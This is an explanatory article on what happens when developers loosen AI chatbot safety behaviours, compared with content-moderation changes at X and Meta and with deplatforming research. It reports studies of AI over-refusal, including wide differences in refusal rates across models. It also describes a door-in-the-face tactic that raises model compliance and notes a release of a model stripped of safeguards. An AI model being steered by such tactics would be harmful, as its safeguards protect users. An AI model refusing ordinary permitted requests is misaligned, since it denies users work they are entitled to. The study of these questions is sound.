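# What happens when developers deliberately loosen an AI model's safety behaviors

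## Which safety behaviors can be loosened, and how the effect is measured

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model to refuse less often. Users had complained that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could have answered safely and moralized before answering others. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. The old model's reply opens with what it cannot help with, while the new model's reply includes a request for the bow's draw weight.

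This is a small example of loosening, a developer's deliberate decision to weaken or remove a safety behavior. A safety behavior is anything a chat model, or the product around it, does to avoid harm. The most familiar is the refusal, a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Warnings are also safety behaviors, as are filters that block an image before the user sees it. A refusal of a harmless request is called an over-refusal. The archery reply was a mild case, since the old model did discuss the physics after its preamble. How much harm a loosening causes, how soon someone notices and how hard the change is to reverse all depend partly on which part of the system the developer changed.

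### Where a developer can loosen

Some developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Users and outside businesses cannot override its hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. They can override its defaults. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. A developer can loosen the guidelines by deleting a rule or turning a hard rule into a default, but the effect on users comes later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the present, and says that training may lag behind it. The same delay applies when a developer restores the old text. The date a change is announced can therefore be months earlier than the date the model's behavior changes.

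Training is the slowest way to change a model's safety behaviors. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer rewards some answers and penalizes others, and can make the model refuse less by changing the examples or the rewards. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from training a yes-or-no decision on the request to judging the safety of the answer, as its *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains. The developer then has to test and release the new version. Going back can be fast if the old model is still running, but it also undoes the new version's other improvements. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, changed refusals but also made 26.8 percent fewer factual errors on questions in fields like medicine and law when it could search the web. A company that wanted the old refusals back would have to give up that improvement or train again.

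The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Changing it requires no training, so an engineer can deploy new wording the same day and restore the old wording just as easily. The effect varies widely between models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 36 prompts about protein design under several system prompts. Depending on the wording, refusal rates moved by 27 to 87 percentage points on the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, but by at most 7 on two Claude models from Anthropic. The Claude models' stability may come from Anthropic's service rather than the models themselves, because 99.8 percent of Anthropic's outright refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues read this as a sign that the service uses a few standard refusal templates.

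Filters are separate programs that check requests to the model or its answers. A developer can loosen a filter by raising the score at which it blocks content or by removing a category from its list. Developers can change and restore these settings within hours, though a filter needs training to catch something new. Filters can also hide a change in the underlying model. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on tests for forbidden sexual content, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, cites safeguards in ChatGPT outside the model as a way to limit the problem. If someone later relaxes those safeguards, users will see the effects of both changes at once.

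Adding a product feature can itself loosen a model's safety behaviors. The developer can usually switch the feature off within a day, but users will easily notice that it is gone. xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, and harm followed within days. OpenAI also planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotica, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisors and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

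A developer can also change who has access to a behavior without changing the model, for example by allowing it only for adults or vetted professionals. Rewriting such a rule takes minutes, but building the check needed to enforce it takes much longer. A Crítica describes adult mode as conditional on a way to verify ages and keep minors out. Access rules also let a company be stricter with some groups than with others. In August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter mode for teenagers and tried to enroll young users automatically, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). At the end of October, it announced a reduction in practical weapons information for under-18s, along with limits that apply at any age, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

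A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. The Chinese lab Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On August 31, a startup called Abliteration launched a version of the model without many of the usual safeguards, as Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026).

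### Accidents and attacks

Abliteration's product counts as a loosening by Abliteration, not by Z.ai. Many other problems with chat models don't come from a decision to loosen safety behaviors. Training can teach a model behavior that the developer never wanted, and OpenAI says it treats such a departure from the Model Spec as a serious bug.

Users can also shift a model's behavior without any change by the developer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for a negative opinion about some class of institutions, either straight away or after the model had refused a more extreme version of the request. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3 percent of the time when asked straight away and 65.8 percent of the time after refusing the extreme version. The same tactic lowered compliance by 23 points on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. People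 who set out to defeat safeguards exploit this kind of sensitivity, and their successes are weak evidence of what a deliberate policy change would do.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model's odd behavior is accidental or intended. This is a good reason for developers to publish guidelines, so that readers can at least check whether the behavior is what the developer says it wants.

### Why developers loosen

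The complaint about over-refusal has merit. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts in computational biology, and outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. The prompts covered dangerous pathogens and toxins as well as ordinary human proteins, so not every refusal was a mistake, and three models failed to refuse even a control set that every model should have refused. Still, it is hard to see how any one view of the risk could justify both the lowest and highest rates. Over-refusal can also do more harm than annoying a user, since one refused step in an automated research pipeline stops every step after it.

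Competition also gives developers a reason to reduce refusals, since a user who is refused can easily switch to a rival's chatbot. Weidener and colleagues note that developers now advertise lower rates of false refusal with each new generation, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than earlier versions. Engagement is another motive, and the one companies are least willing to admit. OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, which suggests that the temptation exists.

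Companies present other reasons as matters of principle. Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025), and when critics attacked the plan to allow erotica, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's moral police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). Political bias is a related worry. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revision to support "intellectual freedom." Under it, the model should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda, but should still refuse to give instructions for a bomb.

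The motive matters for a forecast. Fewer lectures about archery and a new supply of erotica affect different requests, and they attract different users.

### Estimating the effect

Suppose a company loosens its chatbot's safety behaviors for private users on May 1 but does not change the version for business customers. Reviewers count the harmful answers from each version.

| | April: conversations | April: harmful answers | May: conversations | May: harmful answers | Harmful answers per million, April to May |
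|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private users (loosened) | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1,500,000 | 450 | 200 to 300 |
| Business customers (unchanged) | 500,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 120 | 200 to 240 |

Harmful answers need to be measured per conversation, because more use produces more of them. The total more than doubled, from 200 to 450, but private users also held 50% more conversations in May. The rate rose by 50%, from 200 to 300 harmful answers per million conversations.

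That before-and-after comparison attributes the whole increase to the loosening, even if something else in May contributed, such as a viral trick for getting around safeguards. Something of this kind was happening, because the rate among business customers rose by 40 per million with no change in their rules. If the rate among private users would have risen by the same amount without the loosening, the loosening accounts for 100 − 40 = 60 per million. That is 90 extra harmful answers across May's 1.5 million conversations, compared with the 250 suggested by the raw count.

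The comparison depends on that assumption, which may not hold. People use a chatbot differently at work, so their rate might have moved differently in May whatever the company did. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, a change made for other reasons that allows them to compare outcomes with and without it. For example, a licensing dispute might delay a feature in one of two similar countries. The developer can do better by randomly assigning users to the old and new versions.

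Rates can also mislead. If the loosening attracts a million new users with harmless questions, the rate of harm may fall while the number of people harmed rises. A compliance rate, the share of requests of a given kind that the model fulfills, doesn't measure how many such requests arrive, and more may arrive once people learn that the model now fulfills them. Social platforms use a measure closer to exposure called prevalence, which is the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content, so a rule-breaking post that nobody sees adds nothing to it.

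The effects of loosening are harder to interpret in a real release than in the example. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3 Instant's answers stayed within policy less often than the previous version's for self-harm (89.5 percent, down from 92.3) and sexual content (86.6 percent, down from 92.6), but more often for nonviolent crime (92.1 percent, up from 83.2). OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the figures don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. In a live trial, the company saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, but the system card doesn't give the trial's size or the rates. The release also changed tone and web search, so these numbers can't show whether fewer refusals caused the drops, and the system card doesn't claim that they did.

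Harm scores and refusal rates can also mislead when used alone. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* puts refusals in the lowest category of its harm scale, so a model can earn a good score by declining to answer, and its harm scores make sense only alongside its refusal rates. In Weidener and colleagues' biology test, xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risky requests from benign ones but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Half of the 18 leading models gave hedged but helpful answers to some of the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no count of refusals does not capture.

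Measured compliance can depend on what comes before the question. In Jordan's main experiment, a reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way, and asking a single harmless question first lowered compliance by 17.8 points on average. Changes to the standard can also affect results. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec better than in May 2024, but said that part of the gain might come from changes in the policy.

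### Why social platforms serve as a comparison

Chat models have been mass products only since late 2022, and their developers rarely publish how often harmful answers turn up in ordinary use. Social platforms have a longer record. Between them, X, Facebook and Reddit have relaxed speech rules, banned users and communities, and let some of them back, all on publicly known dates. Much of what people post there is public, so outside researchers have been able to measure the changes. Loosening a chat model's safety behaviors is a similar decision, because a company weakens a rule it had applied to millions of people, often after complaints that the rule was paternalistic or politically slanted. The clearest difference is that a platform passes on what its users write, whereas a chat model writes the answer itself.

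## What happened when X and Facebook relaxed their speech rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on October 27, 2022, after promising fewer restrictions on what people could post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced looser rules of its own on January 7, 2025. Musk later said that hate speech was getting fewer views, and Meta said that the level of hate speech on its platforms was stable. Outside researchers counted hateful posts and comments and found large increases. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things, and the same problem could easily arise when a chatbot company reports on the effects of loosening its model's safety behaviors.

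### X after the purchase

The purchase brought many changes at once. Most of the company's workers left, including many on the team that handled abuse. X disbanded its outside advisory council on safety, reinstated several influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate, and in April 2023 deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. A comparison of hate on X before and after the purchase reflects the combined effect of these changes and of events outside the company.

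Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, made that comparison for January 2022 to June 9, 2023, when Musk's time as chief executive ended. They collected posts containing at least one word from a list of hate terms, in five randomly chosen five-minute windows a day. A slur alone is weak evidence of hate, because people also quote slurs to condemn them or reclaim them. So they ran the posts through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, and kept those that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity and no more than 0.3 for sexual content. To check the filter, they read 100 random posts from before the filtering, of which 44 were clearly harmful, and 100 from after it, of which 91 were.

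By this measure, hate posts rose about 50 percent, from an estimated 2,179 a week before the purchase to 3,246 after it. The trend is more informative than the totals, because the estimates cover only overt hate in English that uses a listed term, and the researchers scaled them up from a sample of about 3,000 posts over 17 months. An average week contributed roughly 38 posts to the sample before the purchase and 56 after.

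To check whether people were simply posting more about everything, Hickey and colleagues collected posts containing the common words "thing," "any" or "tell." The weekly number of these rose by 8 percent, from 17.0 million to 18.4 million, so hate posts rose by about 39 percent relative to ordinary activity (1.50 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.39). The largest spike in hate posts came in April 2023, when Bud Light featured a transgender woman, Dylan Mulvaney, in an advertisement. Without the worst week, hate posts rose by 44 percent, or about 33 percent relative to ordinary activity.

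Posts with transphobic slurs rose the most, from 115 to 418 a week, while racist posts rose by 42 percent and homophobic posts by about 30 percent. Deleting the transgender protections may have contributed, but X did so in the same month as the Bud Light controversy, and the researchers could not see when or how X enforced its rules.

X's reply to findings like these was its stated policy of "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach," which meant leaving more hateful posts up but showing them to fewer people. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which track views moderately well (a correlation of 0.61). If the policy had worked, likes per hateful post should have fallen. They rose from an average of 2.4 to 2.7, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Ordinary posts also gained likes, from an average of 9.3 to 10.0. These results are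 weak evidence against X's claim.

The paper's figures for total likes are inconsistent. According to the abstract, likes on hate posts doubled, but the results show a rise of 70 percent, from 4,158 to 7,066 a week. For ordinary posts, the introduction gives a rise of 4 percent and the results section gives 24 percent, but the weekly counts rose 32 percent, from 64.0 million to 84.6 million. Based on the counts, likes on hate posts grew by about 29 percent relative to likes in general. Using the 4 percent figure would make that gap look twice as large.

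Hickey and colleagues do not claim that X's policies caused the rise in hate speech. They could not see the company's internal policies, procedures and staffing, so they could not tie the rise to any particular change. The timing also suggests that policy changes are not the whole explanation, because hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, when the old rules and staff were still in place. The researchers suggest that users may have expected looser moderation, since Musk had promised it. The midterm elections followed within two weeks of the purchase and may have added to the rise. The baseline sample corrects for the volume of posting but not for events like these, which would require a comparison with a similar platform that kept its rules.

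If users did react to the promise, a forecaster would have to measure the change from the announcement, because a comparison that starts on the day of the purchase counts part of the effect as "before" and understates it. The increase lasted until at least May 2023, so it was more than a burst of users testing the new owner. An earlier study of the first weeks had found a rise of about 100 percent. Hickey and colleagues attribute the difference between that figure and their own mostly to a common insult that they dropped from the word list and to high levels of hate in the weeks just before the purchase.

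Musk had also promised to defeat spam bots. The researchers found no drop in activity by coordinated accounts, and a random sample of accounts looked more bot-like after the purchase than before. They searched for such accounts only among ordinary posts, so their results don't show how much of the hate came from bots.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta announced its changes in a post titled "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes." According to the advocacy group UltraViolet (2025), they included ending Meta's fact-checking program in the United States and removing policies on "immigration, gender identity, and gender." The looser hate speech policy applied worldwide.

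Meta also changed how it enforced its rules. Until then, its software had searched for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and removed them before anyone complained. Meta kept this proactive enforcement for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on user reports for lesser ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the score others needed to remove a post, and in some cases required several layers of review before removal. It continued to hide some harmful content, such as bullying, from teenagers. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reports that Meta scaled back proactive enforcement against hateful conduct, bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement.

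Meta also stopped limiting political content in people's feeds and began recommending it more actively. This drew far more people into political arguments without changing anyone's right to post. That shift affects how to interpret everything measured afterward.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. That implies hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day, a real problem comparable to over-refusal in an AI model.

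### Meta's own figures

Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent. A company can cut mistakes by removing less, though, so the share of removals that are correct is a better test. The first worldwide figures for that share, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is at most a modest improvement on the 80 to 90 percent implied by the estimate for December 2024, so most of the drop in mistakes probably came from the drop in removals.

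Automated removals fell by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, which takes the numbers from Meta's transparency reports. User reports were supposed to make up for some of this drop, but they rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a correct removal, they would have replaced only about 3 percent of the lost automated removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018.

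For a rough estimate, assume that 10 to 20 percent of the earlier 35 million removals were mistakes, and 10 percent of the later 17.2 million. Meta then made 1.8 to 5.3 million fewer wrongful removals in six months, and 12.5 to 16 million fewer correct ones. For each mistake avoided, two to nine rule-breaking posts stayed up that the old system would have removed. The error rates may cover more kinds of content than the removal counts, so the true ratio could fall outside that range. Whether the change was worthwhile also depends on how bad the posts were, and Meta says it mainly reduced enforcement against less severe violations.

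Despite this, Meta's measure of how often people see rule-breaking content hardly changed in most areas. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, or about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed this to a spike in sharing in March. Prevalence rose again in the third quarter, which Meta said was largely because new training changed how reviewers labeled the samples. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025, Ynetnews reports.

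Violent and graphic content is the exception. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to about 0.09 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.19–0.20 percent by the third. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports a drop to 0.15–0.16 percent at the end of 2025, after the company adjusted its automated detection. By mid-2026 prevalence had risen again, which Meta attributed to real-world events, and at 0.20–0.21 percent it was about three times the level before the loosening. The reviewer training inflated the series in the third quarter of 2025, so part of the increase is an artifact.

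But Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, rather than to labeling, and said it had since taken measures to counter the increase. This is unusually strong evidence because Meta can see its own systems and had good reason to prefer another explanation.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that none of the figures from 2025 are comparable with earlier ones. When Meta permits something it used to forbid, that content no longer counts toward prevalence, no matter how many people see it. This objection is hard to answer for hateful conduct, where Meta removed whole protections. Measured prevalence could stay flat under the narrower definition even if it would have risen substantially under the old one. SMEX also argues that weaker automated enforcement makes prevalence look lower because Meta detects fewer violations. This argument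 is less convincing because Meta estimates prevalence from samples of content that reviewers label, so a post that the automated systems miss can still appear in the sample.

### Abuse of members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, reported very different results in June 2026. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before Meta's changes and the six months after. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600. They included calls for politicians to be murdered, assaulted or raped, according to Security Management.

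The headline figures are raw counts, which adjust for neither the volume of comments nor the change of government. The volume matters a great deal here, because the number of comments in the sample rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by it gives the following rates:

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change in number | Per million comments, before | Per million comments, after | Change in rate |
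|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 820 | 1,360 | 1.7 times |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 3,140 | 5,360 | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 7,140 | 7,130 | none |

So the average comment was about 1.7 times as likely to contain a threat or hate as before, and no more likely to contain harassment. The rest of the increase came from the extra comments, and Meta's decision to promote political content probably contributed to those. The fourfold increase matters more to a representative's staff, who have to deal with every threat, but the 1.7-fold increase is a much better measure of the effect of looser moderation.

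Threats against Donald Trump, which the center counted separately, rose from 800 to 1,900. If they come from the same set of comments, their rate fell slightly, from about 360 to about 340 per million comments.

Ynetnews reported that the classification was about 79 percent accurate. This probably means that about 79 percent of the comments people checked had the right label. It can't mean that the models misjudged a fifth of all comments, because that would have produced more than a million false alarms, far more than the few thousand threats. Errors of that size would change the totals, but the ratios would still be about right if the errors were equally common in both periods.

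The change of government is harder to account for. Trump took office less than two weeks after Meta's announcement, and a new administration gives people much to be angry about. Drawing equally on both parties helps if anger moved from one party's politicians to the other's, but not if it grew overall. Elections can also produce jumps like this. *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, by Christopher, describes CCDH research that found a fivefold increase in threats against candidates on X in the run-up to the November 2026 midterms. X had loosened its rules years earlier, so the campaign is a more plausible explanation for the timing.

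Two facts suggest that politics doesn't fully explain the rise in threats and hate. The six months before Meta's change included most of the 2024 presidential campaign, so the starting level should already have been high. Harassment per comment also didn't rise, though it probably should have if people had simply become angrier.

A simpler mechanism could also explain the increase without any change in what users wrote. Outsiders can generally collect only the comments that Meta has left up. Suppose people wrote 2,000 threats per million comments in both periods. If Meta removed 59 percent of them before the change and 32 percent after, researchers would find 820 per million and then 1,360, exactly the increase in the table. This is at least plausible, because automated removals fell by about half in the same months. The loosening would then have exposed threats that people had been writing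 all along. Similarly, if a chatbot developer relaxes a filter, harmful answers could start reaching users who had been asking for them for months.

Explicit calls to kill a politician still break Meta's rules. Many of the comments the center cited as examples disappeared shortly before the study came out, Ynetnews reports, although Meta had not addressed them directly when WIRED asked. The rise in threats therefore provides evidence about weaker enforcement but little about the new wording of the hate speech policy. Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said it could not comment fully without a detailed review.

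For a smaller study, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January 1 and April 7, 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that antisemitic comments averaged 6.5 a day until February 4 and nearly 30 a day afterward. The jump came four weeks after Meta's announcement. Meta may have turned off an automated moderation system that day, but it was also the day Trump proposed, with Israel's prime minister beside him, that the United States take over Gaza. Meta called the methodology flawed and said that the old rules would have allowed all but one of the quoted examples, according to JNS. If the examples are typical, looser rules can't explain the increase, and the Gaza proposal is the better explanation.

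*How Meta's new Content Moderation Policies affect Gender-based Violence* reports that toxic language began to rise in mid-December 2024, before Meta announced any changes, and later settled 30 to 40 percent above November's level. Musk's promises could explain an early rise on X, but Meta's users had no comparable warning, so something else probably started this one.

### What users noticed

UltraViolet, the LGBTQ organization GLAAD and the campaign group All Out surveyed about 7,000 active users of Meta's platforms, mainly women and LGBTQ people, and published the results in June 2025. According to GLAAD, 72 percent of respondents saw more hate aimed at protected groups than before January, and 92 percent felt less protected. Two-thirds had witnessed harmful content.

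The survey is weak evidence of how much hate increased. The organizers were campaigning for Meta to restore its old rules, and people who answer such a survey are likely to care about the issue already. Respondents were also comparing the present with their memory of the previous year, after months of news about Meta's rule changes. The figure for witnessing harmful content can't show a change because there is no 2024 figure to compare it with. Meta declined to comment on the survey, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

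Still, the respondents belong to the groups whose protections Meta removed, and a general sample of Facebook users would include too few of them to reveal an increase confined to those groups. The loss of protection is also partly a matter of fact, since people are right to feel less protected when a policy stops banning an insult against them, even if nobody has used it yet.

### Why the findings don't contradict each other

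Meta calculates prevalence by dividing views of rule-breaking content by all views on Facebook. The CCDH study covers one of the most hostile parts of the site. After the change, the share of abusive comments in its sample rose from 1.1 percent to about 1.4 percent. If comments of the kind it sampled account for one in every thousand views on Facebook, that increase would add 0.0003 percentage points to site-wide prevalence, which Meta reports to two decimal places. Threats against politicians could increase many times over without visibly changing Meta's figure.

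Different definitions of hate speech widen the gap between Meta's figures and outside reports. Meta doesn't count speech that it now allows, while an outside classifier or an offended user applies the same standard as before. Meta can therefore honestly report stable hate speech in the same year that women and LGBTQ users honestly report more of it.

Meta's prevalence figures are good evidence that an average user's feed changed little, apart from violent content, but poor evidence about the people abusers target. For those people, the counts from Congress are better evidence once adjusted for volume. They suggest that threats and hate per comment rose by around 70 percent, with an unknown part of the increase due to politics. The comparable figure for X, about 39 percent, covers the whole platform and a narrower kind of speech. The methods behind the two figures differ too much to average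 them, but both are far below the fourfold increase reported in headlines.

### The forecast of 277 million harmful posts

In early 2025, before any of these results were available, the CCDH forecast that Meta's changes would lead to 277 million extra harmful posts a year. When it published the study of Congress, the center wrote that it had predicted a surge. It was right about the direction, at least for the comments it studied, but that doesn't confirm the size of the forecast.

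Nobody can count all the harmful posts on Meta's platforms, but the drop in automated removals gives an idea of the scale. Meta removed 17.8 million fewer pieces of content in the first six months. At that rate, the drop would be about 36 million a year, roughly an eighth of the forecast. Even if Meta had stopped these removals completely, the drop would have been 70 million a year. The forecast must therefore have covered a much wider range of content than the removal figures do, or it was several times too high.

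The drop in removals is also an imperfect measure of added harm. Some of the posts that Meta no longer removes were harmless, which was the point of the change, and others were seen by almost no one. Removal counts also can't show how much new abuse people may write because they no longer expect consequences. On the available numbers, tens of millions of additional rule-breaking posts a year is a defensible estimate for the areas where Meta cut back. The total would reach 277 million only with a large change in what people write, and there is little sign of that in the prevalence of bullying, which moved by a hundredth of a percentage point.

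## What banning and reinstating accounts shows

Platforms have banned many people and reinstated far fewer, so researchers know much more about bans than about returns. The effect of a ban may not simply reverse when the ban is lifted. If users saw 10 percent less hate after a site removed a group, they might not see about 10 percent more once the group came back.

The two effects can differ, though. While a ban lasts, followers find other things to read, and the influencer may build an audience on a rival service and have little reason to return. Lifting the ban would then have less effect than imposing it did. It could have more effect if news coverage of the return draws a bigger audience than the influencer had before, or if other users conclude that nobody is enforcing the rules.

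Deplatforming, which means removing a person, group or community from an online platform, can stop harmful activity or displace it to another service. In a study that follows only one site, both outcomes look like success.

### Removing hate groups from Facebook

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), one of the most careful ban studies, examined six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization all at once. Thomas and Wahedi both worked at Meta, so they had records that outsiders can't get, but their employer also had a stake in the results.

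The study followed the removed members' audience, defined as people who had seen more than four of their posts in the previous month or had interacted with them. The sample contained 26,359 people. The date of each removal depended on how fast investigators finished their work, not on the audience's behavior, so audiences whose leaders were still on Facebook could serve as a comparison.

Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day. Afterward, that fell by nearly half a piece, or about 10 percent. The drop remained when Thomas and Wahedi left out posts by the removed members, so deleting the leaders' posts doesn't fully explain it. The audience also wrote slightly less hateful content, but only because it wrote less of everything.

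The averages don't show how the most loyal followers reacted. The quarter of the audience that had most often viewed the removed members saw and posted more hate at first, but within two months both had fallen below their starting levels. Measuring only this group after two weeks would have suggested that the bans backfired.

Thomas and Wahedi could not observe activity on other platforms. They argue that the backlash suggests followers had nowhere else to go, since people who could easily follow the group elsewhere would have become less active on Facebook immediately. This isn't very convincing, because an angry follower can join a Telegram channel and still post more on Facebook. The result is good evidence that Facebook became cleaner, but weak evidence about the rest of the internet.

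### Reddit and the sites that took its users

Reddit's "Great Ban" of 2020 closed more than 2,000 communities. According to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), 15.6 percent of the affected users left Reddit, and those who stayed became 4.1 percent less toxic on average. About 5 percent became much more toxic. An earlier study, *The Great Ban* (2024), found that the users who left had already been the most toxic group. Part of Reddit's improvement therefore came from losing these users, who may have continued the same behavior elsewhere.

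After earlier bans, some users moved to Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared a conspiracy community and a community devoted to mocking fat people with their successors on Voat, and found that toxicity was generally much higher on Voat. The newcomers also affected people who had never belonged to a banned community. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) found that toxicity doubled in /v/funny, Voat's largest general-interest forum. Few of the newcomers became central figures there (a median of 3.3 percent), so the change came from their numbers rather than from a few leaders.

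Former members of banned communities can also bring harmful behavior back from fringe sites. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) tracked former members of three banned Reddit communities. Those who were also active on fringe sites became 68 percent more toxic on Reddit itself, a net increase of 23 percent compared with similar users who stayed only on Reddit. This seems to conflict with the 4.1 percent improvement after the Great Ban. The most likely explanation is that the three communities, which included r/The_Donald and r/Incels, had unusually committed members, while most of the 2,000 communities in the Great Ban did not.

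### Parler and Gettr

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from the shutdown of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until February 25. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panels of people who let the Nielsen Company track their devices. This let them see what people visited, not just what they posted, across eleven fringe services including Telegram.

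One study compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites. Losing Parler cut the chance that a user visited it on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on desktop and 17.6 on mobile, but raised the chance that they visited another fringe site by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 on mobile. Overall use of fringe sites did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The matched samples were small, with 135 Parler users on desktop and 209 on mobile, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The shutdown also came during an unusually heated period in American politics. Still, nothing suggests that closing Parler kept its users away from this kind of site. Visit counts can't show whether they saw more or less harmful material on the new sites.

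Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, studied Gettr, a Twitter clone founded in July 2021. They compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 percent of the banned group were active on Gettr, about five times the 10 percent of those with both accounts.

The study shows that people who lose access to the mainstream site use its substitute far more heavily than people who can still use both. It doesn't show whether most people banned from Twitter moved to Gettr, because it only looked at people who had already joined Gettr.

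The two groups posted similar material on Gettr, and neither became noticeably more toxic over time. People with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where their median score was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, than on Gettr, where it was 0.04. Mekacher and colleagues connect this to the presence of opponents on Twitter, since the group's tweets were more toxic when they mentioned accounts it tended to disagree with. On a site where nearly everyone agrees, there are fewer opponents to abuse. Hostile users who move to such a site may therefore do less damage per post than they did on the original one, at least to the people they used to target, although like-minded users can still organize something dangerous.

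### Influencers

For individuals, displacement seems much less complete. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 influencers. They measured Google searches for each influencer and views of their Wikipedia page, which reflect public interest wherever the influencer now posts. They compared these figures with those for influencers whom platforms banned later.

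Twelve months after a ban, searches for the influencer had fallen by 63 percent and Wikipedia views by 43 percent because of it. The effect was less than half as large for the third of influencers who had been most famous a year before the ban, perhaps because newspapers and other people's posts kept them in view. The true effects may be somewhat smaller, since platforms tend to ban people in the middle of a controversy, when attention is unusually high and about to fall anyway. Less attention also may not mean less harm, because a small, devoted audience could be more dangerous than a large one that was mostly curious.

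### Twitter's bans of January 2021

Two days after the Capitol attack, Twitter banned Donald Trump and began removing about 70,000 other accounts. Two studies from 2025 tracked the effects for more than a year and found quite different results.

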